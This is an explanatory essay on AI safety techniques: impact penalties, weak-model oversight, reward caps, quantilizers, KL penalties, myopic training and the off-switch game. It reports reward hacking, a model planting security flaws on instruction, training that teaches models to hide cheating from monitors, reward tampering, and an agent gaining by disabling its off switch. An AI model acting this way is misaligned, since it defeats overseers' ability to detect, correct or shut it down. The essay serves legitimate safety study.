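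*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect the reward, and many are so fragile that a careless agent destroys them. The experimenters score side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

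Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Large penalties made the agents so inactive that they never completed their tasks. On boards with spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, the agents tended to destroy the spawners. This was the sushi problem again, since the penalty counted changes the agents had not caused.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. Their single auxiliary goal came from a small neural network trained to compress pictures of the board into one number. On the task with spawners, the agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an unpenalised agent and caused 39 percent of its side effects. On the other three tasks,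 it caused about 28, 63 and 75 percent of the unpenalised agent's side effects, and on one of these it also earned less reward. On boards without spawners, the simple penalty often prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation, but the agent usually lost more reward.

These were good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but the method was sensitive to its settings. The main experiments used λ = 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers. Causing 39 percent of the usual damage is also a great improvement if the damage is a few broken patterns, but a much smaller one if a single side effect could be fatal.

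### Adjusting the penalty while the AI works

In both sets of experiments, the designers had to find a good λ by trial and error. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ change in response to the AI's mistakes and replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be weaker language models. The main AI proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing, and rates each for usefulness. Each overseer scores every action, and an action's impact is the sum, across overseers, of the differences between its score and the default's. The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × impact.

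After each decision, the system learns whether a violation occurred. It then updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (violation − α)

Here "violation" is 1 or 0, α is the rate of violations the designers will accept, and η (eta) is the step size. With α at 5 percent, one violation raises λ by 0.95η, and it takes 19 safe decisions to undo the increase.

The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Above some value λ̄ the penalty is so strong that the system always chooses the default, which by assumption causes no violations. So λ can never rise above λ̄ by more than one step. But every violation beyond the accepted rate pushes λ up, so there can only be a limited number of them. Starting from λ = 0, the share of violations over T decisions is at most

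α + (λ̄/η + 1) / T.

With α = 0.05, η = 0.3 and λ̄ = 3, this limit is 8.7 percent after 300 decisions and 5.1 percent after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The patch it put the most effort into had a 50 percent chance of containing a security flaw that the experimenters had told it to plant. The patch it put the least effort into never contained a planted flaw and served as the default. Ten overseers, all running the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches without knowing what kind of flaw to look for.

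| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates were close to their targets, so weak overseers can restrain a stronger model to a chosen degree. But at the 5 percent target, the system accepted 15 sabotaged patches while solving only seven more problems than the default did.

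The method did better on a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of such games in which people have labelled the ethical violations. With a target of 15 percent, the rate of violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the average reward was 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 the model earned without a penalty. With a target of 5 percent, the rate fell to 6.2 percent, but the average reward also fell, to 39.5.

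Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate of violations is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The update rule makes this problem worse because λ falls slightly after every safe decision, so an AI that would do harm under a weak penalty will eventually face one. A target of zero would stop λ from falling, but with the numbers above the system could still commit 11 violations while λ was rising. Designers could start with λ at λ̄, but the AI would then always choose the default.

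### Would any of this hold for a superintelligence?

Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned against relying on this, because the AI might go from doing nothing straight to doing something dangerous. This can happen with the delivery robot if crossing the room lowers the auxiliary goal by 11 instead of 3. The long route is then worth 4 − 11λ and the short route 6 − 16λ. No value of λ makes the robot choose the long, safe route, because that route is better than staying at home only if λ is below 0.364, and better than the short route only if λ is above 0.4. As the designers lower λ, the robot stays at home until λ falls below 0.375, then takes the short route and breaks the vase.

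The safe range disappeared because the useful work had a large impact of its own. This assumption is artificial for a robot with a box, but realistic for the tasks people would most like to give a superintelligence. A cure for cancer would change how long people live, what hospitals do and how governments spend their money. Even a modest task could have a large impact. Yudkowsky has proposed a test case in which an AI puts two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and does nothing else. The strawberries themselves would change very little, but people who saw them would know that such a thing was possible. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the mere news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and the future of AI development.

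Designers can exempt the changes they want from the penalty, as in the stock-market example. This is more promising than listing harms, because people usually know what they are asking for. But if they ask for a cure for a disease, they would have to exempt the consequences of the cure as well as the cure itself, and some of those consequences are unforeseeable.

It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean. In Wainwright and Eckersley's example, an AI driving a car concludes that the least disruptive thing to do is take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, the AI would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one for every task. If a superintelligence ran a power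 grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and almost anything else it did would look harmless by comparison. Overman and Bayati's guarantee depends on having a default that is always safe.

Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's options, but not necessarily people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point and proposes putting a limit on harm to others ahead of the agent's own objective. A factory robot's options overlap with its owner's, because a broken machine is useless to both. The overlap is much smaller for an AI that doesn't need people. It might be able to achieve all its auxiliary goals equally well whether or not a distant town had drinking water.

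All these penalties are also proxies, so a more capable maximiser will be better at finding plans whose real impact is much larger than their measured impact. Using a second agent is one such plan, and people found it by thinking about the formula for a while. Armstrong and Levinstein say of their own patches that patching stops when nobody can think of more reasons why a design is unsafe, which may be well before the design is safe.

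An impact penalty could still make a moderately capable AI safer, particularly one with a narrow task and a safe default, but relying on one would be unwise if the AI can outthink the people who wrote the penalty.

### When the penalty depends on getting caught

The penalties described so far depend on the AI's predicted effects. Developers of language models can more easily penalise what a monitor catches. The monitor is often another model that reads the AI's actions or reasoning. In the vase example, the robot's owner might deduct points whenever a camera shows a broken vase. The robot could then avoid the penalty by going round the vase, or by breaking it and hiding the pieces under a carpet.

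Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analysed when training would lead an agent to hide its cheating. In his model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a way that the monitor detects less often. The penalty for detected cheating is the loss of the reward. Hiding takes some effort, so without a penalty the agent does better by cheating openly. With a penalty, it does better by hiding its cheating if the expected penalty this avoids outweighs the effort. Concealed cheating then becomes more common during training wherever it is also better for the agent than honest work.

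Suppose the reward is 1 and the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating but only 30 percent of concealed cheating. The effort of cheating subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff, and the effort of hiding it subtracts another 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 on average and concealed cheating 0.6. If honest work on a solvable task earns 0.7 after effort, the penalty succeeds and the agent works honestly. But on a task it cannot solve, honest work earns nothing, so training favours concealed cheating. The monitor then detects far fewer violations, and the developers may conclude that they have fixed the problem.

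A larger penalty does not reliably help, because it also strengthens the incentive to hide cheating. With these numbers, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm, a penalty of more than twice the reward would remove the incentive for concealed cheating. If the monitor caught only 5 percent of concealed cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 17 times the reward. Developers can't tell from the monitor's reports how much concealed cheating it catches, since the reports leave out whatever it missed.

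This is a simple model, and real training may not follow it exactly. But Hochberg cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. Unsolvable tasks are also common enough to matter. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

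Hochberg finds two changes that need not favour concealment. Developers can remove the reward for cheating whether or not anyone detects it, for instance by repairing the flaw that the cheat exploits. They can also reward the agent for reporting honestly that it cannot do a task, and check some of the reports. In the example, such a report would have to earn more than 0.6. However, developers can only repair the flaws they find, so those that their monitors miss may remain.

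OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, citing the risk that the model would otherwise learn to conceal its misbehaviour. This keeps the monitors informative, but the model still earns reward for the flagged behaviour.

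## Does it help to limit how hard the AI optimises?

An impact penalty changes what the AI maximises, but the AI still searches for the highest-scoring plan, which may cause harm that the penalty doesn't measure. Designers could limit the search itself by capping the reward, letting the AI settle for a good enough plan, keeping its behaviour close to what people ordinarily do, or stopping it from planning far ahead. These limits don't require designers to know beforehand which harms to look for. But an AI that searches less hard also finds fewer of the good plans that nobody has thought of.

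### Caps and good-enough plans

Capping an AI's reward does not limit the resources it uses to secure that reward. Bostrom's AI with a goal of exactly 32 paperclips had a capped reward, but it could still go on recounting them. His *Superintelligence* has a version with one million paperclips. Suppose the reward is 1 if there are a million and 0 otherwise, and the AI calculates a 99.9 percent chance that it has succeeded. A recount that raises this to 99.99 percent adds 0.0009 to the expected reward, and the reward includes no penalty for recounting.

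Designers could penalise effort. If each recount lowers the reward by 0.0001 and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, a second recount would add only 0.00009 before the penalty, so the AI stops after one. But the penalty has to cover everything the AI might use up or disturb, which brings back the problem of measuring impact.

Caps can work better on people. In a comment under *When to use quantilization*, an essay on limited optimisation, a reader imagines a school that pays teachers a bonus if their pupils' test scores reach a threshold, but nothing more for higher scores. Good teachers expect to reach the threshold anyway, so if they care at all about what their pupils learn, they have little reason to teach to the test. Weak teachers still have a reason to. A strict reward maximiser has no goal besides reward, so it keeps recounting.

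A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan above some standard. It might accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of producing the million paperclips, and it would then have no reason to keep counting. But seizing half the world's steel meets this standard, as does building an ordinary factory, and the standard doesn't determine which plan the AI picks. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to reach a threshold.

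### A reward modelled on appetite

Some researchers have proposed rewards that resemble hunger, where relieving a need is rewarding only while the need lasts. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether such a limit protects the reward from tampering. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a task reward of up to 1. They also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. Metoyer defined the agent's drive as the sum of the squares of its needs, which starts at 0.75, and paid the agent at each step

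drive before the step − drive after it.

Over a whole episode, the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the shaping reward for the boat, so the total reward from the needs is the starting drive minus the final drive. No behaviour can make this total more than 0.75.

Some agents also had a button that set all their needs to zero. The first press earns up to 0.75 in reward, but later presses only recover what the agent lost as its needs grew again. In the settings Metoyer checked, the best policy presses the button once or twice and then completes the task. Yet the agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another task the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. In one comparison, agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a button learned it in one. With a penalty of 0.1 per press,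 agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

The cap worked as the mathematics predicted, but the agents still failed because a learning program doesn't go straight to the best policy. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they were useless but not dangerous. They were also small networks that began with no knowledge of their world. A superintelligence would probably not get stuck in this way, but it would have the same reason as the paperclip maker to keep securing its reward.

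### Choosing at random among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the quantilizer at a 2016 workshop as a way to rule out most extreme plans without listing them. It starts from a base distribution that gives the probability of each action, for example how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected reward and keeps the best-scoring ones, up to a total base probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

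MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. With invented figures and q = 0.1, the choice looks like this:

| Plan | Expected profit | Ordinary trader | Quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and profit from it | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Buy a carefully researched portfolio | 9 | 9.9% | 99% | 0% |
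| Buy an index fund | 5 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer causes a crash ten times as often as an ordinary trader, and ten times is the worst it can do. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, so rescaling them to a total of 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q. If D(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does, which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives

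expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million choices and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand choices. This bound holds no matter how much reward the disaster would earn, and the designers don't have to know what the disaster is. It also limits the chance that the quantilizer will build a maximiser, as a satisficer might, provided that people very rarely build one.

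In the stock-market example, the designers could also discard the top 0.1 percent of plans, including the one that causes the crash. A forum discussion, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, suggests that this works if most of the danger lies in the very highest-scoring plans and lower-scoring ones are good enough, as when an AI stacks blocks. If the designers knew how the errors in the reward were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile, but a small mistake about that distribution can change the result a lot.

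Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the proxy reward can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only to a limited extent. If the proxy could also underrate actions without limit, ordinary behaviour might include rare disasters that equally rare, enormous benefits offset on average, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the disasters. In that case, only imitating people carries a guarantee.

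Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. A car meant to reach a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers exploited all three flaws. Quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing got a higher true reward than the maximisers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Much of the safety in these tests seems to have come from imitating people.

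Random choice can also protect an agent from a faulty reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that visits every state, lists those with a high observed reward and settles in one of them at random. If a thousand states make the list and ten of them are there only because a sensor is broken, the agent has a 1 percent chance of settling in one of those ten. A maximiser would always choose a faulty state if that state had the highest observed reward. Random choice helps only if faulty states are rare among the high-scoring ones, and an AI that can build its own delusion boxes might have many ways to fake a high score.

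### Where the guarantee runs out

Taylor's bound applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which people take one time in a hundred, so that ordinary behaviour leads to it one time in a million. If each step has the highest expected reward when it comes up, an agent with q = 0.01 that chooses step by step takes all three with certainty. Each choice can make a step 100 times more likely, so three choices can make the disaster a million times more likely.

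The agent could instead choose its whole plan at once, with a single factor of 100 covering everything it does. But this leaves little room for improvement at each step. Over 10,000 decisions, if the agent spread its allowance evenly, it could make each action only 0.05 percent more likely than in ordinary behaviour. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions, and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy without qualitatively more work than ordinary optimisation needs. However, it assumes that the harms from different decisions are independent, which seems to exclude disasters like the one above, where the harm comes from the combination of decisions.

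The bound also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people take some action one time in a hundred and it always ends in disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might take it every time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that designers need a distribution they could sample from many times without getting a bad result, and that nobody knows how to write one down. The natural substitute is a model trained to predict what people do.

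Cohen and colleagues discuss quantilizers as a possible way to avoid reward tampering, and Cohen explained his main concern about them in an interview with Hear This Idea. Every real situation is at least slightly new, so a good model of human behaviour gives a small probability to many actions that no person would take, because it cannot rule them out. If each of these actions has a one-in-a-million chance, and the designers set q at one in a trillion to get superhuman results, the bound allows the quantilizer to make each action a trillion times as likely, so it could choose any one of them with certainty. In Cohen's words, "you're really just optimizing". He suggests a model that leaves the doubtful probability unassigned and asks for a human demonstration instead.

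If the imitation were exact, Cohen thinks that even a one-in-a-trillion quantilizer would be very useful and unlikely to take over the world. What a quantilizer can achieve depends on what people might do by chance. With q = 0.01, it performs roughly as well as the best of 100 ordinary attempts. If one ordinary attempt in a trillion would lead to a cure for cancer, q has to be about one in a trillion before the AI is likely to find it. The bound on harm is then useful only if ordinary attempts cause disasters much more rarely than that. The method suits tasks at which people occasionally do very well and almost never do terrible harm.

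### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often apply a softer version of the same idea to language models. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty for how far the model has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The model maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

where β (beta) sets how heavily the distance counts, and the KL divergence is the measure in bits that also appears in the March theorem. The policy that maximises this total multiplies the reference probability of each action by 2^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Stopping the training early has a similar effect.

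This method responds to the size of the reward, whereas a quantilizer responds only to the ranking. In the stock-market example, with ordinary traders as the reference policy, the difference is large:

| β | Cause a crash | Researched portfolio | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 9.9% | 89.9% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 9.7% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

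The quantilizer bought the researched portfolio 99 percent of the time. No value of β comes close to that rate, because the difference in profit between the portfolio and the index fund is tiny compared with the profit from a crash.

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless prove that limited optimisation can be useful, in a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the designers can convey only a few bits of information, K, about what they want. For any K above zero, there is some proxy reward with at most K bits of information, and some strength of penalty, that together make the agent do better on average than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that, with some probability, the best uninformed policies differ in how good they turn out to be. Under their earlier theorems, an agent with the same few bits but without the penalty would cause a catastrophe.

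When β is very large, the agent behaves almost exactly like the reference policy. Lowering β slightly from there changes the expected true reward in proportion to the covariance between the proxy reward and the true reward under the reference policy. A little optimisation therefore helps if outcomes with a higher proxy reward tend to have a higher true reward. In the stock-market example, if a crash has a true reward of −1,000, the covariance is negative, and even the slightest optimisation lowers the expected true reward because the harm from extra crashes outweighs everything else.

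Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some suitable proxy exists, but the designers' own proxy may not be suitable. The law also gives no method for finding the right β, and the improvement might be very small. The designers could search for the right value by lowering β until the results got worse, but they would need to measure the true reward and notice the decline before it did irreversible damage.

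Kwa and others (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare, but much less rare than on a bell curve. Suppose that for any large number M, the reference model has a 1 in M² chance of giving a worthless answer that the proxy overrates by M points. A new policy could give that answer with probability 1/√M and otherwise behave like the reference model.

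| Overrated by (M) | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the new policy | Rise in proxy reward | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.27 bits |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.005 bits |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.00008 bits |

Further down the table, the proxy reward rises without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero, so no value of β prevents this. The true reward hardly changes, because the new policy nearly always does what the reference model would have done. Training has therefore achieved almost nothing, despite the high proxy reward. If the overrated answer were disastrous, training would be harmful, because in the last row it makes that answer 10¹⁸ times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have made it at most 100 times as likely.

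Kwa and others found that this failure does not occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. For example, if a 20-point error is a million times rarer than a 0-point error, and a 40-point error is a million times rarer still, the penalty for seeking out large errors grows as fast as the gain. They also measured several reward models trained on human ratings and found errors consistent with light tails. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but other sources of reward may differ.

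Capping the reward helps here, even though it didn't stop the paperclip maker from recounting. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent with the KL penalty is at most 2^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model to take any given action. With β = 0.15 that is about 100, so the agent has nearly the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Like the quantilizer's, this guarantee offers little protection if the reference model is unsafe.

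### Looking only a short way ahead

Many of the most worrying plans bring reward only after a long delay. An agent might gather resources for years or behave well until it can take control of its reward signal. Designers could therefore train agents to maximise only near-term reward.

Google DeepMind's MONA (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to do this without making the agent short-sighted about its task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for all the later rewards it leads to. With MONA, a step earns credit only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. The agent relies on the overseer to look ahead, and learns to take steps that the overseer thinks are wise.

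Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its program passes thorough tests 60 percent of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training credits the trivial tests with a return of 1 and the thorough ones with 0.6, so the model learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, a reviewer assigns the credit for the tests, and might give the thorough ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.3. The reviewer only has to prefer better tests, and doesn't have to realise that the model could cheat.

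The researchers tried a two-step coding task of this kind, a task in which a language model could pass hidden information from one step of its reasoning to the next, and a grid world where an agent could interfere with the camera that monitored it. Ordinary training led to reward hacking over several steps. MONA prevented it without anyone having to detect the hacking and without using any information that ordinary training lacked. These were small, artificial tasks designed to contain a multi-step hack. MONA does not prevent a cheat that fits into a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Reviewers must also base their approval on foresight, because if they learned to approve of whatever had led to high scores before, they would bring the trivial tests back.

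Cohen also says in the Hear This Idea interview that he finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to get the next hour's reward. But he is concerned that if the hour ends when a clock sends a signal, the agent could try to stop the clock. A safe horizon therefore has to be shorter than the time the agent needs to interfere with the clock, which may be much less than the time it needs to take over the world.

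A short horizon also fails to prevent tampering if tampering is quick. Suppose an agent cares only about its next 100 rewards, earns 0.6 per step for honest work and would earn 1 per step if it controlled its reward signal. If it could take control at once with a 95 percent chance of success, its expected reward would be 95 from tampering and 60 from honest work. If it needed 150 steps to take control, it would gain nothing by trying.

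Cohen's own proposal is to make it physically impossible for the AI to tamper with anything outside a sealed room before the episode ends. An operator sits in the room with the AI, asks it questions and rewards its answers. The episode ends before the operator leaves, or as soon as a detector finds that information might escape. The AI could still flatter or deceive the operator for a higher reward, but it would gain nothing by influencing what the operator did afterwards. It could learn from all its earlier episodes but would maximise reward only in the present one. The drawback is that the AI can be useful only through what one operator understands of its answers.

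These arguments assume that the agent really has a short horizon. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that deceiving overseers means giving up reward now for reward later, so an agent that cares only about the present should have no motive for it. But a short horizon does not make an agent good at working out what people want. In the essay's example, an agent meant to imitate people sees somebody buy paperclips, concludes that people try to acquire paperclips, and converts the universe into them. Training on short-term rewards might also produce a model with long-term goals, just as the shield-collecting agent ended up with a goal its designers had not chosen.

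### Would developers accept the loss?

Marklund and colleagues regard the loss of value from limiting an AI's capabilities as an important open problem. Developers already use KL penalties and early stopping, so they will accept some limits. But these can also improve a product by preventing a model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, so their use is weak evidence that companies would accept a limit that made their product clearly worse. A limit can greatly reduce performance. In Overman and Bayati's software experiment, the 5 percent target roughly halved the number of problems the system solved.

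Competition makes choosing q harder. A company that lowers q from 0.01 to 0.0001 gets roughly the best of 10,000 attempts instead of the best of 100. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million choices, the bound on the risk rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. The company keeps the extra profit, while most of the extra risk falls on other people. A rule that applied to every company could remove this advantage, but inspectors would have to check the base distribution as well as q, because a cautious q could be meaningless if the model behind that distribution imitates people badly.

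Cohen would prefer developers to use only imitation, and offers his other designs for those who won't. Imitation and its close relatives are most acceptable for work that people can already do, where an AI can be valuable because it is cheap and fast. Much of the appeal of a superintelligence is that it might do things nobody knows how to do, such as cure cancer. To get such results from a quantilizer or a KL penalty, developers would have to loosen the limit, perhaps until the guarantee no longer ruled out a disaster.

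## Can an AI be safer if it is unsure what the reward should be?

An AI under a tight limit does not search as hard, but it still treats the reward its designers wrote as the definition of success, so it has no reason to ask whether they meant something else. Russell instead proposes an AI whose only purpose is to realise human values. It starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them from people's choices. A delivery robot of this kind would not know whether its owner minds a broken vase, so it could gain by finding out.

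### Learning the reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning can infer that the owner values coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with using this method directly. The first is that the robot could end up wanting coffee for itself, which designers can prevent by making the owner's reward its goal. The second is that the method assumes the owner acts as efficiently as if the robot weren't there. An owner who wanted to teach the robot would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

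"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which the human knows and the robot does not. Since both gain when the robot understands θ, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and expects the human to make whatever is worth most.

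| Human makes | Robot infers | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | θ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average | 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84 |
| One of each | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2 from the robot's better decision.

Finding the best strategies for such games takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced it by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their method doesn't assume that the human is perfectly rational. In their larger games, the best strategy for the human still involved teaching the AI.

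Without teaching, the robot may remain unsure of the human's goal, however rational the human is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for cases where one action suits two goals. Suppose someone who wants tea has to fill the kettle, while someone who wants coffee is equally likely to fill the kettle or switch on the espresso machine. If the robot initially thinks both drinks are equally likely, seeing the person fill the kettle raises its probability for tea to only 67 percent. The person could show that they want tea by taking out a tea bag first.

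### The written reward as evidence

Designers can also write a reward function and have the AI treat it as a clue. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If w is a possible true reward and ŵ the written one, then

P(ŵ | w) ∝ exp(β × true return under w of the behaviour that ŵ produces in training)

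where β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. The AI works backwards from ŵ to the probability of each w. If two possible true rewards would have favoured the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives no evidence about which is right.

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot tested it only in rooms without vases, so the robot considers it equally likely that a broken vase is worth −5, 0 or +5. The short route is then worth 1, 6 or 11, which is 6 on average, and the long route is worth 4. A robot that maximises the expected reward therefore still breaks the vase. To benefit from its uncertainty, it has to be cautious or ask about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot cautious by having it plan for the worst reward it considered plausible. In the worst case here, the short route is worth only 1, compared with 4 for the long route, so the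 robot goes round the vase.

The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a grid world whose designer writes a reward for dirt, grass and targets but forgets about lava. Lava is absent from the training map but covers 5 percent of the test map. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. The cautious robot usually avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on raw observations. It did less well when a program had already classified each patch as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a reward that explained behaviour based on those classifications and also work out how unsure of that reward to be. In another test, two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava, much as points stopped tracking progress in the boat race. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

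This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask its designer more questions. The robot must also start with a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. That was easy for four types of terrain, but would be much harder for everything a superintelligence might affect.

### The off-switch game

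Uncertainty can also give an AI a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

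| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a human who always decides correctly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. The advantage comes from the human knowing which it is. If lightning switched the robot off 40 percent of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from acting at once.

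The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and e the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). If p is above one half, waiting is better only when

e < 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts, so the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

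| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

People would sometimes want an AI not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might consider adults about as reliable as toddlers, and it could be wrong about their reliability or about its own judgement.

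People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favours waiting. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess).

Sensitivity here means how much the human's probability of allowing the action increases as the action's value rises, averaged over the robot's belief about that value. More uncertainty can therefore make the robot more willing to wait, but a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants makes worse decisions, and the loss is greater when it has more options.

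### When the AI has learned all it can

In the basic game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision about the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. Suppose the human in the first example makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch and study the human until it was certain of the action's value, without losing any value in the process, that would be worth 6.

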